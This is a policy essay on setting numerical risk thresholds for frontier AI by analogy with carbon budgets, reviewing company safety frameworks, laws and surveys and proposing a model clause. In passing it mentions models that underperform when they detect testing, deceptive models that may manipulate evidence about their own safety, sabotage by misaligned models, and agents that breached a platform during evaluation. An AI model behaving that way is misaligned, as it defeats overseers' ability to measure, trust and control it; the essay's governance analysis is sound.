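Governments never agreed how sure they want to be of staying below 2°C, but they can look up in a table how many tonnes of CO2 can be emitted for each level of certainty. AI companies and their regulators have no such table. They have set most of their limits in words that don't specify how much risk is too much or how sure anyone must be that the actual risk is below that level.

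At the 2024 AI summit in Seoul, 16 companies promised to set thresholds at which severe risks "would be deemed intolerable" unless adequately reduced. Koessler and colleagues note that the companies could define these thresholds by a model's capabilities, estimates of risk or other factors. Most have chosen capabilities. According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the Centre for the Governance of AI, 11 companies have followed Anthropic in adopting a safety framework, and lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union have built on these frameworks.

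The documents can be compared by whether they set a limit, whether that limit is a number, whether it comes with a required confidence level, which uncertainties they cover, and who decides whether a model is within the limit.

### The European safety margin

The EU's AI Act requires companies that offer the most advanced general-purpose AI (GPAI) models to assess and reduce "systemic" (large-scale) risks. The *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) describes one way to comply. The independent experts who led the drafting call the Code a voluntary tool in a statement reproduced in *AI Act Documents*. A company can therefore decline the Code but must still meet its obligations under the Act.

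Companies that sign the Code compare each risk with acceptance criteria and must include a safety margin. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) says the margin has to allow for a model becoming more capable after the assessment, tests that failed to bring out everything it could already do, and safeguards that people get around or switch off.

This coverage is wider than that of the carbon budgets, whose percentages include only the uncertainty in warming per tonne of CO2. But the Code doesn't specify how large the margin must be. Suppose a company decides that a model needs stronger safeguards once it can complete half the steps of a dangerous task, and its new model completes 42 percent of them in tests. With a margin of 5 points, the company can carry on as before, but with 10 points it must add the safeguards. An outsider can't tell from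 either margin how likely it is that the model can really complete more than half.

Companies can also choose how to express a risk. Ziosi and colleagues list the Code's examples, which include a rating such as "moderate" or "critical", and a percentage range for the probability paired with a euro range for the damage. The Code also accepts a full probability distribution. The percentages look most like a carbon budget, but a range of 1 to 5 percent means little unless the company states how confident it is that the true figure lies within that range.

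The Code's firmest wording is about methods. Companies will often have to use methods that are at least state of the art, unless a risk "can be conclusively ruled out" with less advanced ones. Taken literally, "conclusively" requires certainty, which no finite set of tests can provide. A company that treats 95 percent confidence as conclusive could use less advanced methods than one that requires 99.9 percent.

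Ziosi and colleagues report that companies' frameworks often leave out the margin. Companies also apply their thresholds in different ways, whereas in American aviation the regulator sets the acceptable frequency of catastrophic accidents for everyone.

### Anthropic's "strong argument"

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published the first framework of this kind in 2023 and rewrote it in February 2026. The July version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates the company's own plans from its recommendations for the industry. The earlier policy committed Anthropic to reducing the risk from its own models to an acceptable level, whatever its competitors did. The company now argues that if it paused alone, developers with weaker protections could set the pace of AI development, so it can't promise to follow the stricter industry recommendations alone. GovAI considers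 it better, on balance, to be honest about such constraints than to retain commitments that a company won't follow.

The recommendations are meant to keep catastrophic risks "reliably low". For each dangerous capability, a developer "should make a strong argument" that catastrophe will not follow. If a model could help people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons, the developer must argue that individuals and small teams won't become "significantly more likely" to cause catastrophic harm.

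This rule omits two numbers. It uses "significantly" in place of a numerical limit on the added risk, and "strong" in place of the confidence required that the added risk is below that limit. Two developers who reach opposite conclusions may not know whether they disagree about the limit or the confidence. One might tolerate an added risk of 1 in 10,000 per year, while the other tolerates only 1 in a million. Or they might agree on the limit, but one accepts 80 percent confidence while the other wants 99 percent.

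Anthropic does use numbers to define capabilities. A model crosses the threshold for automating AI research if it could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. A doubling of the pace of AI progress also counts, if automation plausibly explains much of it. In Anthropic's example, "effective scaleup", which combines more computing power with better algorithms, grows ninefold a year, so doubling the pace would mean two years' growth in one, or an 81-fold increase. These figures help to show when stronger safeguards are due, but not how good the evidence for those safeguards has to be.

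The policy does have a rough order of confidence levels. Once sabotage by a misaligned model is "plausible", a developer needs a "strong" argument against it, so the requirement takes much less evidence to trigger than to satisfy. The standard also rises with capability. Once AI systems can automate research, Anthropic calls for "very high evidentiary standards", because the systems may have produced much of the evidence about their own safety and could have manipulated it.

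Under an earlier version of the policy, Anthropic's tests were supposed to include a safety margin called a "6x scaling buffer", so that they would give warning before a sixfold increase in scale took a model past a dangerous level. In its October 2024 review, Anthropic reported that it had not designed the tests in one area to establish this buffer, and that its techniques couldn't predict one with confidence. It had relied on observations and rough predictions instead, so it couldn't tell whether it was meeting the margin.

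A similar difficulty arose in February 2026, when Anthropic had to judge whether Claude Opus 4.6 had crossed a threshold for AI research. The company decided that it had not, but wrote that "confidently ruling out this threshold is becoming increasingly difficult" and that the assessments were more subjective than it would like. To avoid relying on these assessments alone, it also published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model. That was a reasonable response, but "confidently" still has no stated level. If staff had put the chance that the model had crossed the threshold at 8 percent, they could have ruled out a crossing with 90 percent confidence but not with 95.

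Since the rewrite, Anthropic has also committed to publishing Risk Reports, which it says "quantify risk across all our deployed models". The policy describes them more loosely, as assessments of overall risk that also explain whether a model's benefits justify it. Anthropic aims to have independent experts review the reports. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, can request a review and must approve the reviewers.

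Weighing risks against benefits in this way is closer to cost-risk analysis than to a carbon budget. In principle, large enough benefits could justify any level of risk. To check such a decision, an outsider would need to know both Anthropic's estimate of the risk and how it weighs that risk against the benefits.

### Other company frameworks and state laws

OpenAI's 2025 framework also ties capability levels to particular safety and security standards. Ziosi and colleagues contrast this with Meta's framework, under which the company may withhold a model or stop developing it if it crosses a threshold. Both companies still start from what a model can do rather than from a probability of harm.

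In its 2023 framework, OpenAI planned to account for uncertainty by testing models it had deliberately adapted to be dangerous, which it called the "worst known case". This resembles choosing a high percentile of the TCRE, because both assume that things are worse than the central estimate. But the tests cover only the dangers that the testers know about. Because the worst known case isn't drawn from a probability distribution, as a carbon budget's percentile is, nobody can say whether it is worse than 60 percent or 95 percent of the possibilities.

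Google DeepMind defines "critical capability levels" as the minimum abilities a model would need to cause severe harm along a foreseeable path. Under the February 2025 version of its framework, the company could make a model at such a level generally available only after a corporate governance body judged the model's safety case "adequate". A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough. The body's members therefore chose the required confidence each time they approved a case, whether or not they put a number on it.

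Collman, Rogero and Brewer, in *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, examined OpenAI's 2023 framework and early 2025 versions from Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and xAI. None of the five stated how much risk the company would accept after applying its safeguards, and none described a process for producing probabilities. The reviewers believe that building superintelligence would most likely end in disaster, so they are not neutral, but anyone can check this finding against the frameworks. The paper predates Anthropic's Risk Reports.

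The American state laws leave much of the choice to the companies. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than a billion dollars of damage. Large developers set their own thresholds and must publish a framework that describes them. The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. A regulator could test a claim that a risk is below 1 in 10,000 against the company's own calculations, but would find it much harder to show that a claim of "low" risk was false.

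The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 would have forbidden the release of a model that created "an unreasonable risk of critical harm". The governor signed the act that December after agreeing on amendments that brought it closer to California's law. The original ban would have set a limit on risk, but a court would have had to decide what "unreasonable" meant.

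| Document | Limit | Numerical? | Required confidence | Uncertainties covered | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice, 2025 | Acceptance criteria for each systemic risk | Optional | No figure; a safety margin of unstated size | Later gains in ability, weak tests, failing safeguards | The company, subject to the AI Act |
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Recommendations for the whole industry | For capabilities only | "A strong argument" | Misuse, theft of models, deceptive models, manipulated evidence | Anthropic for now; it would prefer third parties |
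| OpenAI, 2023 and 2025 | Capability thresholds | Not as a probability of harm | No figure | "Worst known case" (2023) | The company |
| Google DeepMind, February 2025 | Critical capability levels | Not as a probability of harm | An "adequate" safety case | Foreseeable paths to severe harm | A corporate governance body |
| California's SB 53, 2025 | None of its own | For severity only | No figure | Left to each company's framework | The company |

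None of these documents gives a percentage for how sure anyone must be that a limit holds. Companies revise their frameworks often (Anthropic issued five versions between February and July 2026), so the table applies only to the versions it names.

Any numbers in the documents describe how bad a disaster would be or how capable a model is. The Paris Agreement also lacks a stated confidence level, but climate scientists could fill that gap by calculating budgets for several probabilities. AI researchers can't yet do this reliably, and many doubt that a number should settle the matter.

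### Should a risk estimate decide?

Koessler and colleagues argue that risk thresholds should inform decisions about AI systems without determining them, at least until risk estimates become more reliable. For example, if a system's estimated risk exceeded the threshold, the company might have to tell its board or a regulator, who could have the power to veto the release. Or the company might have to run more thorough tests, perhaps with outside evaluators.

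They treat the handling of uncertainty as one of three value judgements behind any threshold, along with how to weigh harms against benefits and how much the cost of safeguards should count. The margin of safety, they suggest, should be larger for harms that are more serious and harder to reverse. As a precedent for stricter treatment of large accidents, they cite the Dutch nuclear regulator, whose limit for an accident that kills 10 × N people is a yearly probability of:

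1 / (100,000 × N²)

An accident that kills 10 people may therefore have a yearly probability of at most one in 100,000. The limit is one in 10 million for 100 deaths and one in a billion for 1,000 deaths. Each tenfold increase in deaths requires the accident to be 100 times less likely, whereas a rule based only on expected deaths would require it to be 10 times less likely.

Copying a number from another industry wouldn't settle the level for AI, because limits differ widely between industries. For accidents that kill 1,000 people, the annual risk that regulators consider acceptable ranges from one in a million to one in 100 billion, a factor of 100,000. Koessler and colleagues think regulators are better placed than companies to set the level for AI, since the public would bear much of the harm.

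A fixed threshold can stop a company from seeing a risk estimate and then deciding that the risk is acceptable. But it also gives the company a reason to produce a low estimate. Koessler and colleagues suggest having different people judge each step towards a biological attack, from the idea to the release of the weapon. Suppose there are five steps, and attackers have a 60 percent chance of completing each step they reach. Their overall chance is 0.6⁵, or about 8 percent. If every assessor says 50 percent instead, the estimate is about 3 percent, less than half what it should be. Using separate assessors would make it harder to manipulate the total on purpose, but it wouldn't prevent this error if they were all slightly too optimistic.

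### What the experts said

Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, tested some of these ideas on 166 experts in September and October 2024. The experts rated statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). These are some of the average scores:

| Statement | Average score |
|---|---|
| If a system exceeds a risk threshold, the company should examine it further before release | 1.49 |
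| Companies may play down risks to stay below a threshold | 1.44 |
| Thresholds should account for uncertainties | 1.38 |
| The lack of reliable ways to estimate risk makes thresholds hard to set and apply | 1.23 |
| Risk thresholds should inform decisions about release | 1.22 |
| Thresholds should be quantitative or semi-quantitative | 0.62 |
| Exceeding a risk threshold should lead to a strict decision rule | 0.00 |

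The experts wanted thresholds to reflect uncertainty but were much less keen on making them quantitative, and nearly a third neither agreed nor disagreed that they should be. Responses on a strict decision rule averaged exactly zero, which could reflect either widespread indifference or two opposed camps. Either way, the survey gives little support to a rule that would automatically block a release, as a chance constraint would if officials applied it strictly.

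The experts firmly rejected letting companies alone set thresholds (−1.43) and mildly rejected letting governments alone set them (−0.42). They preferred panels that included both, along with academics, civil society and affected people (1.08). Respondents outside the private sector leaned in favour of deriving capability thresholds from risk thresholds, with an average of 0.70, while those in it were close to neutral at −0.08.

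The survey results are not fully independent support for Koessler and colleagues' position, because Jonas Schuett worked on both the survey and the earlier paper. The survey team also cautions that its questions may have implied that thresholds are desirable. In a separate public consultation, one participant objected that "no one knows or can agree on how to determine the probability".

The same problem came up in a discussion at the AI Action Summit in early 2025. The UK AI Security Institute and the OECD brought together representatives of AI companies, the EU's AI Office, and the nuclear and aviation industries, which already work under numerical limits. According to the OECD's account, some participants pointed out that AI systems keep changing, have many uses and have caused few recorded incidents from which to estimate a rate. Others replied that nuclear power was also new when people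 first discussed thresholds for it.

The nuclear example shows that an industry can start with poor risk estimates and improve them, but it does not show that AI risk estimates will improve quickly enough. Reactors of one design behave alike, so experience with one helps to estimate the risk of the next, but a new AI model may have abilities that its predecessor lacked, so experience with the earlier model may help less.

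Participants also warned against applying one standard to every danger, because the evidence differs so much. Cybercrime is well established, while AI systems acting on their own are a newer concern. If a regulator demanded the same confidence for both, a company might have too little data to show that the newer risk was low. This might be the right outcome, since the danger could be real, but the regulator should realise that the rule would then ban some systems. Participants added that numerical thresholds can hide the value judgements behind them.

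Collman and colleagues draw the opposite conclusion from the weak evidence. They want companies to put a number on their uncertainty, even if it is a guess, because critics can then challenge it. Their example is Anthropic's 2025 policy, which made no commitments about highly persuasive AI on the grounds that nobody understood the capability well enough. They argue that a well-supported claim that the risk was below a stated percentage would have justified the omission, but that a lack of understanding does not.

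This is a good argument for publishing risk estimates, but a weaker one for basing decisions on them alone. A company can publish a rough probability, explain the reasoning behind it and also consider other evidence when making the decision. Koessler and colleagues also want companies to practise making risk estimates, so the two groups disagree less than their tone suggests. But readers may mistake a guess for a measurement. Ziosi and colleagues warn that risk scores can hide uncertainty and give a false sense of precision.

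### From attack scenarios to probability distributions

To say how sure it is that a risk is below a limit, a company needs a distribution of possible risks. The most developed methods for estimating one are in cybersecurity. Ziosi and colleagues describe a framework by Malcolm Murray and others in which researchers choose representative attacks, break each one into steps and estimate what would happen without AI. They then use test results and other indicators to estimate how much AI changes each step, and combine the estimates statistically. Researchers have used the method to build nine models of cyber risk.

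An invented example shows what such a calculation can provide. Suppose criminals make 1,000 ransomware attempts a year against small firms, in which they lock a firm's data and demand payment. They succeed 5 percent of the time and cause €200,000 of damage with each success, so the yearly loss is €10 million. A new AI model would raise the number of attempts to either 1,200 or 1,800 and the success rate to either 6 or 10 percent. If all four combinations are equally likely, the results are:

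| Attempts per year | Success rate | Yearly loss (€ million) | Increase (€ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,200 | 6% | 14.4 | 4.4 |
| 1,800 | 6% | 21.6 | 11.6 |
| 1,200 | 10% | 24.0 | 14.0 |
| 1,800 | 10% | 36.0 | 26.0 |

The average increase is €14 million. If the limit were €15 million, a company that published only the average would appear to comply, despite a one-in-four chance that the increase was well above the limit. The full distribution shows both the chance of exceeding the limit and the size of the excess.

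Real models need many more inputs, and some of these have no data, so researchers have to ask experts. Ziosi and colleagues write that the proper use and limits of expert judgement for advanced AI remain underexplored. The problem is worst for a loss of human control over AI systems, which has no relevant historical record. A distribution for ransomware is therefore weak evidence that a company could produce an equally well-founded one for the dangers that worry people most.

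The choice of baseline can also undermine a numerical limit. Many companies look at marginal risk, the amount that a new model adds to existing risk. Some compare the new model with their own previous one and others with a competitor's. Suppose a limit allows each model to add up to 0.1 percentage points to the yearly chance of a disaster, compared with the model before it. After ten models, the chance could be a full percentage point higher even though every model met the limit. Carbon budgets avoid this by measuring all warming from the same baseline.

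Adding up different risks causes a similar problem. In their frameworks, companies mostly judge each risk separately, and Ziosi and colleagues find that there is often no explicit rule for the total. If a company accepted ten independent risks of 1 percent a year each, the chance of at least one disaster in a given year would be 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or nearly 10 percent. The company could be very sure that each limit held and still be running a total risk that nobody had agreed to.

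## Applying the carbon-budget form to AI risk

Carbon budgets show that a public limit can carry a stated probability, which the main AI frameworks and laws do not yet offer. It is tempting to conclude that AI regulators should copy the form. They would set a maximum yearly risk of catastrophe and say how sure anyone must be that the real risk is lower. But carbon budgets work because of particular facts about CO2 and about the institutions that study it. The argument from precedent needs all of these to hold for AI too:

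1. People can measure and control a quantity that drives the harm.
2. Experts broadly agree on a probability distribution for the harm that each unit of this quantity causes.
3. The people who estimate the harm are separate from the people whose activities the rule limits.
4. Governments can choose how much risk to accept without changing the estimate.
5. The rule can absorb revisions to the estimate.

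### A quantity that drives the harm

CO2 suits a budget unusually well because a tonne has about the same effect on temperature whoever emits it, its effect adds to that of earlier tonnes, and the TCRE converts the total into degrees of warming.

The nearest equivalent to carbon emissions in AI is training compute, the number of calculations used to train a model. Regulators can count it, and the EU's AI Act places extra duties on providers of general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. But Koessler and colleagues call compute a "very imperfect proxy" for risk and would use it only to pick out models that need a closer look. Two models trained with the same compute can pose different risks if one stays on its developer's servers and anyone can download the other and remove its safeguards. Better algorithms also let developers reach the same ability with less compute, so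 the effect of each unit changes from year to year.

Test scores are closer to what matters, but they don't convert into risk either. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), a body of 40 experts established by the UN General Assembly, says in its preliminary report that the best score on a set of hard mathematics problems rose from 19 percent in January 2025 to 88 percent in 2026. Nobody can convert that 69-point rise into a change in the yearly chance of catastrophe, whereas a climate scientist can convert 69 gigatonnes of CO2 into about 0.03°C of warming. The scores are also less reliable than CO2 measurements, because a model may have memorised the answers or may underperform when it detects that it is being tested.

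The clearest failure of the precedent is that nothing like the TCRE links compute or test scores to catastrophe, so a regulator can't publish a compute limit with a justified confidence level. The rule would have to limit the estimated risk itself. For some harms, such as ransomware, researchers can connect test results to losses by modelling the steps of an attack, but each model covers only one kind of harm and goes out of date as criminals and defenders adapt.

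### An agreed distribution

The top of the TCRE's likely range is a little over twice the bottom. AI risk has no agreed range to start from, and Ziosi and colleagues describe a "notable lack of stable scientific consensus" about how to manage the risks.

The Straits Times' *UN AI experts warn against ‘apocalyptic’ rhetoric on risks* reports that a former Anthropic employee said AI developers believed the technology could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Several members of the UN panel criticised such language. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who co-chairs the panel, distinguished what scientists know about the risks from what they can only "plausibly extrapolate". The probability of a catastrophe depends mostly on that extrapolation, and experts still disagree about it.

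The IPCC's rule against giving a likelihood without high confidence would also count against publishing a probability of AI catastrophe. An AI panel that followed the rule would describe its evidence only in words, so a regulator would have no number to compare with a required confidence of 67 or 95 percent.

Regulators can set a limit even when estimates of the risk differ. For one amount of CO2 emissions, Meinshausen and colleagues put the chance of exceeding 2°C of warming at 16 to 51 percent, and a regulator could use a range that wide. But if estimates of an AI risk differed by a factor of a thousand, whether a system passed would depend on which expert the regulator relied on.

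### Assessors who are separate from developers

Climate scientists don't own the power stations whose emissions a budget limits. The governments that approve the IPCC's summaries do have interests at stake, but outsiders can check emissions against fuel sales and satellite measurements.

AI developers do much of the risk assessment of their own systems. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI reports that these companies largely design the safety tests, and that government experts mostly see the test data the companies choose to share. The panel concludes that assurance of safety depends largely on developers' goodwill.

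So this premise is false at present, but legislators could fix that, unlike the lack of a TCRE, by giving an independent assessor access to the models and the internal test results. The panel notes that AI lacks the kind of independent assessment that drug and aircraft makers already have to undergo.

### Choosing the risk separately from estimating it

The carbon-budget precedent transfers best to AI in how it separates scientific estimates from political decisions. The IPCC calculates budgets for several probabilities and leaves governments to choose one. An AI assessor could likewise publish a probability distribution for the risk, and a legislature could choose the limit and the required confidence.

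The separation between estimating risk and deciding how much to accept was never perfect in climate policy, where feasibility helped to set the 50 percent level for 1.5°C. It would be even harder to maintain in AI, where many of the inputs are expert judgements. An expert who thinks society should accept more risk for medical progress may unknowingly give lower risk estimates.

Like non-CO2 warming, the risk also depends on decisions that people have yet to make. A developer might keep its safeguards for years or drop them under commercial pressure. The approach that works best for methane would help here too. The assessor can publish one estimate for each set of safeguards, and the developer must then keep the safeguards on which its permission is based.

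### Absorbing revisions

Climate scientists have revised the 1.5°C budget by hundreds of gigatonnes, and governments could still respond because a year of emissions adds only about 0.02°C of warming. Governments would have less time to respond to a revised AI risk estimate because AI systems change so quickly. The UN panel cites a study in which the length of certain software tasks that leading systems can complete doubled every four to seven months, which means it grows roughly three to eight times in a year. An AI risk estimate as old as a typical IPCC report would describe systems that hardly anyone still used.

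Some decisions also can't be undone. If warming exceeds 1.5°C, removing CO2 may reverse part of it, but once a developer has released a model for anyone to download, it can't withdraw the copies, as the panel notes. A revision made after the release can only help people prepare for the harm.

Policymakers can act before they have good evidence, or wait for it and find they are too late. The panel calls this the "evidence dilemma". A rule with a required confidence level forces someone to say in advance what happens while the evidence is poor, though it doesn't remove the dilemma.

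### What an international panel could supply

The best reply to these objections is that a probabilistic limit doesn't need an equivalent of the TCRE. Aviation and nuclear regulators limit the probability of an accident even though no single quantity determines it. On this view, the institution comes before the numbers, as it did in climate science. Climate scientists didn't begin with an agreed distribution, and the IPCC had completed four assessment reports before it published its first carbon budgets in 2013.

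The UN General Assembly established such an institution, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, in August 2025. Its members first met in March 2026. They serve for three years, independently of governments and companies, according to The Standard's *UN report sees enormous potential benefits and big risks from AI*. They published their preliminary report in July. The next annual report is due to inform a meeting of governments in New York in May 2027, according to the web page for the panel's *Preliminary Report*.

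In September 2026 the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published its first thematic brief, on a breach of the AI platform Hugging Face by agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) that OpenAI was evaluating. According to the panel's press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), the brief neither predicts a severe loss of control nor treats uncertainty about one as evidence that AI systems will stay controllable. That position is scientifically careful, but a regulator can't derive a probability from it.

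The panel could still supply much of what a probabilistic rule lacks. It could define the catastrophes whose probability everyone should estimate, compare the available risk models, and publish where experts disagree and by how much. It could also rate the evidence behind each estimate, as the IPCC does with its confidence terms. Its mandate is to be "policy-relevant but not policy-prescriptive", so it would leave the choice of limit to governments.

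Tony Oweke, who negotiated on AI at the UN for a bloc of 134 developing countries, compares the UN's AI panel with the IPCC in *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* (Council on Foreign Relations). The IPCC takes six to seven years to produce an assessment, while the AI panel reports every year. Governments help to set the IPCC's questions and approve its summaries, but they deliberately kept themselves out of the AI panel's work. Oweke warns that governments may ignore findings they had no part in. He also notes that four of the AI panel's 40 members work mainly for large American technology companies, and that the founding resolution did not define the panel's working procedures.

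The panel also covers only non-military uses of AI, and it synthesises existing research rather than inspecting companies. A regulator would need another body to examine particular systems. dpa-AFX's *UN Panel Calls For Stronger Safeguards As AI Agents Advance* reports that 22 countries adopted a declaration on the day the brief appeared, indicating that such an independent supervisory body was needed. The UN Secretary-General noted the call for an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and bring states together "when capability thresholds are crossed". This proposal still relies on capability thresholds rather than risk thresholds.

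The reply partly succeeds. Better institutions could provide separate assessors and more frequent revisions, but even then the evidence may never support a narrow distribution, and a rule has to work while the distribution is still wide.

### A limit with two layers

In an invented example, a regulator applies the carbon-budget form to a wide distribution. The limit on the yearly chance of catastrophe is 1 in 10,000. An assessor's median estimate for a new system is 1 in 50,000, with a 5 percent chance that the true figure is above 1 in 1,000. Because the estimate covers several orders of magnitude, the assessor uses a lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the risk follows a bell curve.

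The 95th percentile is 50 times the median. On a bell curve it lies 1.645 standard deviations above the middle, so the standard deviation of the logarithm is:

σ = ln(50) / 1.645 ≈ 2.38

The limit is five times the median. The chance that the true risk is below the limit is therefore:

Φ(ln(5) / 2.38) ≈ Φ(0.68) ≈ 75%

Φ gives the share of a bell curve that lies below a given number of standard deviations. The mean of a lognormal distribution is the median multiplied by e^(σ²/2):

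1/50,000 × e^(2.38²/2) ≈ 3.4 in 10,000

The system meets the limit with about 75 percent confidence, so it would pass a rule that required 67 percent and fail one that required 95 percent. Yet its mean risk is more than three times the limit, because a few very high-risk cases pull the mean far above the median.

Suppose there is a 5 percent chance that the assessor's whole model is wrong, perhaps because it left out a kind of attack, and that the risk in that case is 1 in 100. The confidence falls to 0.95 × 75 percent, or about 71 percent. The mean rises to 0.95 × 3.4 in 10,000 plus 0.05 × 1 in 100, or about 8 in 10,000.

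| | Original estimate | With a 5% chance that the model is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence that the risk is below 1 in 10,000 | about 75% | about 71% |
| Mean risk | 3.4 in 10,000 | 8 in 10,000 |
| Rule requiring 67% confidence | passes | passes |
| Rule requiring 95% confidence | fails | fails |
| Rule requiring a mean below the limit | fails | fails |

The possibility of a serious modelling error hardly changes the confidence level but more than doubles the mean risk. If the risk given such an error were 1 in 10 instead of 1 in 100, the confidence level would still be 71 percent, but the mean risk would be about 1 in 190.

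The mean matters because it is the chance that a catastrophe happens within the year, given everything the assessor is unsure about. Imagine 100 sealed boxes, of which 99 are harmless and one has a 1 in 10 chance of exploding when someone opens it. A person who picks a box at random can be 99 percent confident that it is harmless, but still faces a 1 in 1,000 chance of an explosion. In the same way, if r is the unknown yearly risk from an AI system:

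P(catastrophe) = E[r]

Someone who cares only about whether the catastrophe happens can therefore combine the two layers into one figure. A carbon budget has only one layer, because its limit is a temperature.

### Why 67 percent can't simply be copied

A 67 percent rule allows the limit to be exceeded in one case out of three, so its safety depends on how far the limit is exceeded in those cases. In the 2026 carbon budgets, 860 gigatonnes of CO2 gives a 67 percent chance of staying below 2°C. In the remaining third of cases, warming exceeds 2°C by only about 0.13°C on average, counting uncertainty in the TCRE alone. In the AI example, before any modelling error, the risk exceeds the limit in a quarter of cases, and the average risk in those cases is about 13 in 10,000, or 13 times the limit.

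The 67 percent level also has no inherent meaning that would apply to AI risk, since it came from the IPCC's vocabulary for likelihood and a political compromise. Governments that use it for CO2 can tighten their plans later, but an AI regulator may have no chance to correct its limits after a catastrophe.

A higher percentile helps, but any rule of this kind ignores how large the risk could be beyond the percentile. Suppose everyone agrees that one design has a risk of 1.1 in 10,000, while another has a 70 percent chance of having a risk of 1 in a million and a 30 percent chance of having a risk of 1 in 100. Under a 67 percent rule, the first design fails because its risk is certainly above the limit, while the second passes even though its mean risk is 30 in 10,000, about 27 times as high.

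A rule on the mean would get this comparison right, but the mean depends heavily on the extreme end of the distribution, where there is the least evidence. The assessor in the original example put the 95th percentile at 1 in 1,000, and another honest assessor could easily put it at 1 in 500. That change would lower the confidence only from 75 to 72 percent, but it would raise the mean from 3.4 in 10,000 to about 9 in 10,000, even with the few impossible probabilities above 1 counted as 1.

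How strict each rule is depends on the spread of the estimate. With the spread in the original example, these are the highest median risks that would pass:

| Rule | Highest median that passes |
|---|---|
| 67% confidence | about 1 in 28,000 |
| Mean below the limit | about 1 in 170,000 |
| 95% confidence | 1 in 500,000 |

At this spread, the rule on the mean works like requiring 88 percent confidence. It would be stricter than the 95 percent rule if the 95th percentile were more than about 220 times the median. The rule on the mean therefore becomes more demanding as uncertainty grows, which is what a cautious regulator wants.

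A limit on the mean risk can also become impossible to satisfy. If there is a 5 percent chance that the assessor's model is wrong and the true risk is 1 in 100, that possibility alone adds 5 in 10,000 to the mean, five times the limit, however safe the system looks in the model. The system could pass only if the chance of such an error were below 1 percent, and few assessors could honestly claim that for a technology this new. The rule would then block most systems that experts thought capable of a catastrophe, unless the regulator accepted a higher limit. That would be a serious drawback, but a 67 percent rule would only hide the problem, since the chance of a catastrophe would stay the same.

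A sensible compromise is to require both a mean risk below the limit and high confidence that the actual risk is below it. The first condition catches systems with a small chance of posing an enormous risk. The second stops a developer from passing when there is a substantial chance, say 30 percent, that its system is slightly over the limit. The learning problem remains, because new evidence can still leave a regulator with no option that meets the rule.

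### A model clause

A clause for a law or a licence could combine these elements as follows:

| Item | Draft wording |
|---|---|
| Limit | All covered AI systems together may create a risk of catastrophe of at most 1 in 10,000 a year. A catastrophe is a single event that kills 1,000 people or more. The regulator divides this limit among developers. |
| Period | The limit applies to each calendar year in which anyone can still use a system, including copies that the developer no longer controls. |
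| Required confidence | The assessor must find that the mean risk is within the limit, and must be at least 95 percent confident that the true risk is within it. |
| Coverage | Both findings must count uncertainty about what the systems can do, who will misuse them, whether safeguards will work and whether the assessor's model is wrong. The assessor must list everything left out. |
| Assessor | A public body makes the estimate. Developers do not choose its staff, and they must give it access to their systems and internal test results. |
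| Review date | The estimate expires after six months, or immediately after a serious incident or an unexpected gain in ability. |
| Failure | A developer that exceeds its share may not train or release a more capable system. It must reduce the risk from its existing systems as far as it can. |

The clause defines the catastrophe to avoid the ambiguity that governments left in "well below 2°C". It also limits the total risk, as a carbon budget limits total CO2, so that the total can't keep growing with each AI release.

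The 1 in 10,000 figure from the example above is lenient by the standards of other industries. *Upper Bounds on Tolerable Uncertainty and Risk* (Zamalloa-Chion, 2025) collects limits from many fields. In the United States, the figures for nuclear reactors are 1 in 10,000 a year for core damage and 1 in 100,000 for a large release of radioactive material. For hospitals and emergency facilities, the target for a sudden and widespread structural failure is about 1 in 10 million a year. The Dutch nuclear limit for an accident that kills 1,000 people is 1 in a billion.

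The period matters because climate policy has confused limits on peak warming with limits for the year 2100. The clause applies to every year, so a developer can't excuse a dangerous year with a safe one later. It counts copies of a model outside the developer's control because they can cause harm long after release.

The text of the AI risk limit includes the required confidence level because the Paris Agreement omits one, which left scientists and advisory councils to choose it. Choosing 95 percent is also a value judgement, but legislators would have made it openly.

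The wording on coverage is there because the percentages in carbon budgets reflect only uncertainty in the TCRE, the warming per unit of cumulative CO2 emissions. A developer's risk estimate could omit much more if it left out an entire kind of misuse. According to Ziosi and colleagues, most organisations do not systematically list the ways people could misuse their systems.

Naming the assessor stops people from choosing between rival estimates, such as the two 1.5°C budgets that different teams published for the start of 2026. AI assessors would disagree about much more than those teams did.

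The expiry date follows from the aerosol revision, which the IPCC left out of its official budget table. Climate scientists now publish updates every year, but six months is a better interval for AI because its abilities grow so quickly. If a new risk estimate is lower than the last one, the regulator should get a second opinion before loosening any limits, since a favourable correction can easily reverse.

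The provision on failure exists because governments did not agree on a fallback in case the 1.5°C budget was missed. It requires a developer to keep reducing the risk even when it can't get back within its share.

An automatic ban is the most doubtful part, because risk estimates are still unreliable and the experts surveyed by Schuett and colleagues gave little support to strict decision rules. For the first few years, a failed test could instead require the regulator to decide within a fixed time and publish its reasons. The developer would have to wait for the decision.

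### Who has to prove it

A required confidence level means little until the law specifies who must reach it. Suppose an assessor is 75 percent confident that a system is within the risk limit. That assessment would keep the system off the market if the developer had to show with 95 percent confidence that it is within the limit, but would allow its release if the regulator had to show with 95 percent confidence that it exceeds the limit.

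In *Establishing AI risk thresholds*, Özcan compares AI with nuclear energy, food, medicines and aviation. In those four sectors, government agencies commonly define the acceptable risk, and companies must show that their products are safe enough before and during use. AI relied mainly on companies governing themselves, under loosely defined conditions and without compulsory outside oversight.

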